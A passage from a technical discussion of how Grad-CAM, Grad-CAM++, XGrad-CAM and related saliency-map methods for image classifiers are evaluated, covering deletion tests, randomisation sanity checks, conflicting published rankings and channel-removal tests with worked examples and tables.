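Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both clearly found pixels that matter to the network, and Grad-CAM did so better. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute its lead to its broader maps. The Grad-CAM++ maps cover only the fingers, while the network apparently uses the whole hand. This explanation fits the average drop well, but it can explain the two curves only if the Grad-CAM++ maps also rank the rest of the hand poorly, for example by giving it the same zero score as the background.

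Grad-CAM did well here even though its weights are not exact for this network, whose head passes both the maximum and the mean of each activation map through further layers. Suppose a channel has activations of 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the head uses only the maximum, with a weight of 1. The gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.25 and gives the map (1, 0.75, 0, 0). The second position is three-quarters as bright as the first, although a small change there would not affect the output. If both positions lie on the hand, the deletion test may not reveal the error.

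The two curves can also disagree. On 180 brain scans, the multi-layer version of SVD-Fusion CAM had the best insertion score (0.847), but its deletion score of 0.510 was worse than Grad-CAM's 0.465. The paper attributes the worse score to the deletion test itself. It argues that the test removes scattered pixels when a map is finely structured, which damages the image less than removing one connected patch, and that the altered scans look unlike any real scan. Both effects are plausible, but the finer map may also have ranked some necessary pixels too low, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

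### Random channel weights as a baseline

Cai used a baseline that is closer to our question. It keeps the activation maps but gives each channel a random weight between −1 and 1. The comparison covers 12 networks and all 50,000 validation images. These are the results for ResNet-50 at the layer before pooling:

| Channel weights | Drop when only the highlighted part remains | Drop when the highlighted part is removed |
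|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.4% | 14.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 13.8% | 43.8% |

The activation maps alone are therefore not enough for a good score, and the weights matter a great deal. But Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ score almost the same in these tests, even though Grad-CAM++ ignores all evidence against the class.

The baseline is also rather easy to beat, because about half of its weights are negative. Random positive weights would be a harder test, because they would produce something close to the total activation, which often marks the main object regardless of the class. Cai's results for transformers are consistent with this. At an earlier layer of Swin-T, the average drop was 86.0% for Grad-CAM, 70.4% for random weights and 52.5% for a method that sums only the positive products of activation and gradient. Cai doubts that this last method gives better explanations,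 since it was one of those that highlighted the animals in the orchid example.

### Randomising the network

A different kind of test changes the network instead of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the replaced layers had learned. Grad-CAM's maps changed, so it passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which the original Grad-CAM paper used in its human studies, failed.

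Passing is a weak requirement. If a method attached each correct readout weight to the next channel, the channels in the four-channel example would get the weights 0, 2, 0.5 and −1 instead of 2, 0.5, −1 and 0. The heat map would be badly wrong, with rows (6, 6) and (−2, −1), but the method would still pass because its weights change whenever the head changes.

Binder and colleagues object to using the test for ranking methods because even a meaningless map of random noise passes easily. Strongly active channels will also probably still contribute strongly under a random head, so a faithful explanation of the randomised network may resemble the original one, and a remaining similarity isn't necessarily a fault.

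If a heat map doesn't change at all when the classifier head and its scores change, it doesn't explain how the head computes those scores. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports a rank correlation of 1.000 between Eigen-CAM's maps before and after randomising the classifier, as expected of a method that doesn't use the head. The correlation was 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. This difference shows that Grad-CAM++ depends less on the classifier than Grad-CAM does, but not how much it should depend on the classifier.

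Smaller differences in score mean little. The paper averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so even unrelated maps would score above zero. When it also randomised deeper layers, the gradient-based methods mostly scored between 0.26 and 0.36, and their scores varied more between random draws than between methods.

Randomising only the head of a network isolates the effect of the channel weights, because it leaves the activation maps unchanged. Ahmed and Syfullah also randomised the final convolutional stage, whose output was their target layer. The hand disappeared from the Grad-CAM maps, which became nearly uniform. But randomising that stage changed the activation maps too, so the result could have occurred even with fixed channel weights.

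### Why published rankings conflict

Results for one method on the same network can differ more from paper to paper than results for different methods do. The table gives average drops on ImageNet, in percent. Poppi and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images, as did Cai, while *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000.

| Network | Source and layer | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM |
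|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Poppi and colleagues, last convolution | 66.4 | 32.9 | 73.8 |
| VGG-16 | Cai, before adaptive pooling | 22.7 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| VGG-16 | Dekdegue and colleagues | 16.9 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Poppi and colleagues, last convolution | 33.0 | 12.8 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Cai, before pooling | 13.8 | 14.3 | same as Grad-CAM |
| ResNet-50 | Cai, last convolution | 16.9 | 21.5 | 40.0 |
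| ResNet-50 | Dekdegue and colleagues | 26.3 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

One cause is the choice of target layer. In Cai's tests on VGG-16, HiResCAM's average drop was 25.1% at the layer before the adaptive pooling but 73.3% at the last convolution, where random weights gave 75.0%. The ReLU between these layers can't cause this difference, because HiResCAM gives the same map on both sides of it.

The likely cause is the max pooling that follows this ReLU in the standard VGG-16. Since only one activation in each 2 × 2 block receives a gradient, at least three quarters of the gradients before the pooling are zero, and the HiResCAM map breaks up into isolated cells. Its average brightness fell from 27.9% to 12.3%, although the trained network's weights were the same in both cases. Multiplying the photograph by such a map removes most of the picture.

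A second cause is the quantity that the map explains. On ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues found a large advantage for Grad-CAM++, while Cai found a slight one for Grad-CAM. In Cai's main comparison, the maps explain ReST instead of the class score, which makes the Grad-CAM maps brighter. Their average brightness was 38.4%, close to the 41.2% of Grad-CAM++, whereas in Poppi and colleagues' comparison they were only half as bright as the Grad-CAM++ maps. On the hand-sign network, by contrast, Grad-CAM had both the broader maps and the lower drop. Much of the disagreement about the two methods therefore seems to concern the size of their maps.

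*Fusion-CAM* also benefits from this preference for bright maps. It combines a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map, weighting each map by the score the photograph gets when masked with it. It then merges the combined map with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. If the two values at a pixel differ by d, the merged value is the larger one minus d²/2. For values of 0.8 and 0.3, this gives 0.675, which is above their mean of 0.55.

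With ResNet-50, Dekdegue and colleagues report an average drop of 13.3% for Fusion-CAM, against 20.1% for Score-CAM alone. This test again masks the photograph with a map, as Fusion-CAM itself does when choosing its weights, so it favors the method somewhat. On insertion minus deletion, Fusion-CAM scored 47.9, only slightly above Group-CAM's 47.6. XGrad-CAM alone had a lower drop than Grad-CAM, but using it in the fusion raised the drop from 13.3% to 14.9%, so the ranking of the separate maps didn't carry over to the combination.

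### When XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM should agree

XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM give the same weights when the target layer comes directly before global average pooling and a linear classifier. A table that shows different results for the two methods on a ResNet therefore needs an explanation.

Cai's results at the last convolution show one way in which the methods separate. Take the earlier channel with values of 2 and −4 before the ReLU, whose gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM gives it a weight of 0.5. For XGrad-CAM, the weight is

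(2 · 1 + (−4) · 0) / (2 − 4) = −1

Multiplying the activations by this weight gives the map (−2, 4). XGrad-CAM marks the second position, although the head receives a zero from it, and counts the first as evidence against the class. If the second activation were −1.9 instead of −4, the activations would sum to 0.1 and the weight would be 20.

The same problem probably explains why XGrad-CAM had a median lift of only 0.65 on the brain scans, worse than a uniform map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* attributes this to the network's Swish activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, because the target layer before it contains negative values. Negative values cause the failure only if a channel's gradients are unequal and its activations sum to a negative number or nearly zero. If the gradients were all equal, the sum would cancel from the formula, provided it wasn't zero.

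This can't easily explain the ResNet-50 results of Dekdegue and colleagues, where XGrad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM (22.5% against 26.3%). Cai found XGrad-CAM much worse than Grad-CAM at the last convolution. Explaining the probability instead of the score wouldn't make the methods differ either, because the gradients within each channel would still be equal. An earlier target layer after a ReLU would be consistent with the results, since its activations are never negative but its gradients can vary between positions. The code may also have differed. Dekdegue and colleagues don't specify the target layer, so their figures can't show that XGrad-CAM's weights are better for this network.

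### Testing the channels directly

Removing channels tests the weights themselves. The right measure is the error that Fu and colleagues computed for their sensitivity axiom. It is the total mismatch between each channel's contribution to the map and the effect of removing that channel, divided by the total size of the removal effects.

The table shows this measure for the four-channel example, with the correct weights and the two faulty sets from this section. Here, each channel's part of the map is averaged instead of summed, so that the correct values match the removal effects exactly.

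| Channel weights | Contribution of each channel to the map's average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Readout weights: 2, 0.5, −1, 0 | 2, 1.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 |
| Flat map: 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Weights on the wrong channels: 0, 2, 0.5, −1 | 0, 6, 0.25, −4 | 2.8 |

Removing channels exposes the faults in both the flat map, which had a perfect average drop, and the misplaced weights, which passed the randomisation test. It also detects the cancelling pair of channels from the start of this section. In real networks, one should first rescale all of a method's weights by the common factor that fits best, because normalising the heat map discards that factor. With a nonlinear head, removing similar channels together, as FD-CAM does, is a useful second check.

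A method can get a channel's total contribution right and still put it in the wrong place, as XGrad-CAM's maps for the two-position channel showed. The masked VGG-16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which could not use the bottom of its activation maps, provides a separate test of location. Neither this test nor the test of totals requires a person to decide where the important evidence should be.

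A third possibility is to assign channels to classes when building the network. Suppose channels 1 and 2 of the example belong to "dog" and channels 3 and 4 to "cat", with a fixed readout weight of 1 for a channel's own class and 0 for the other. The correct weights for "dog" are then 1, 1, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM reproduces them up to a common factor, but Score-CAM doesn't. If hiding part of the photograph sets the activations there to zero, Score-CAM gives the two "cat" channels about a tenth of the total weight, because channel 2 is active in the regions that the "cat" channels' masks leave visible.

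Grad-CAM's success with such a simple head follows from algebra, however, so it isn't evidence of how the method would do with a nonlinear head. The assignment also fixes only which score a channel feeds into, so a "dog" channel might respond to leads or lawns. The correct heat map would then have to mark those.
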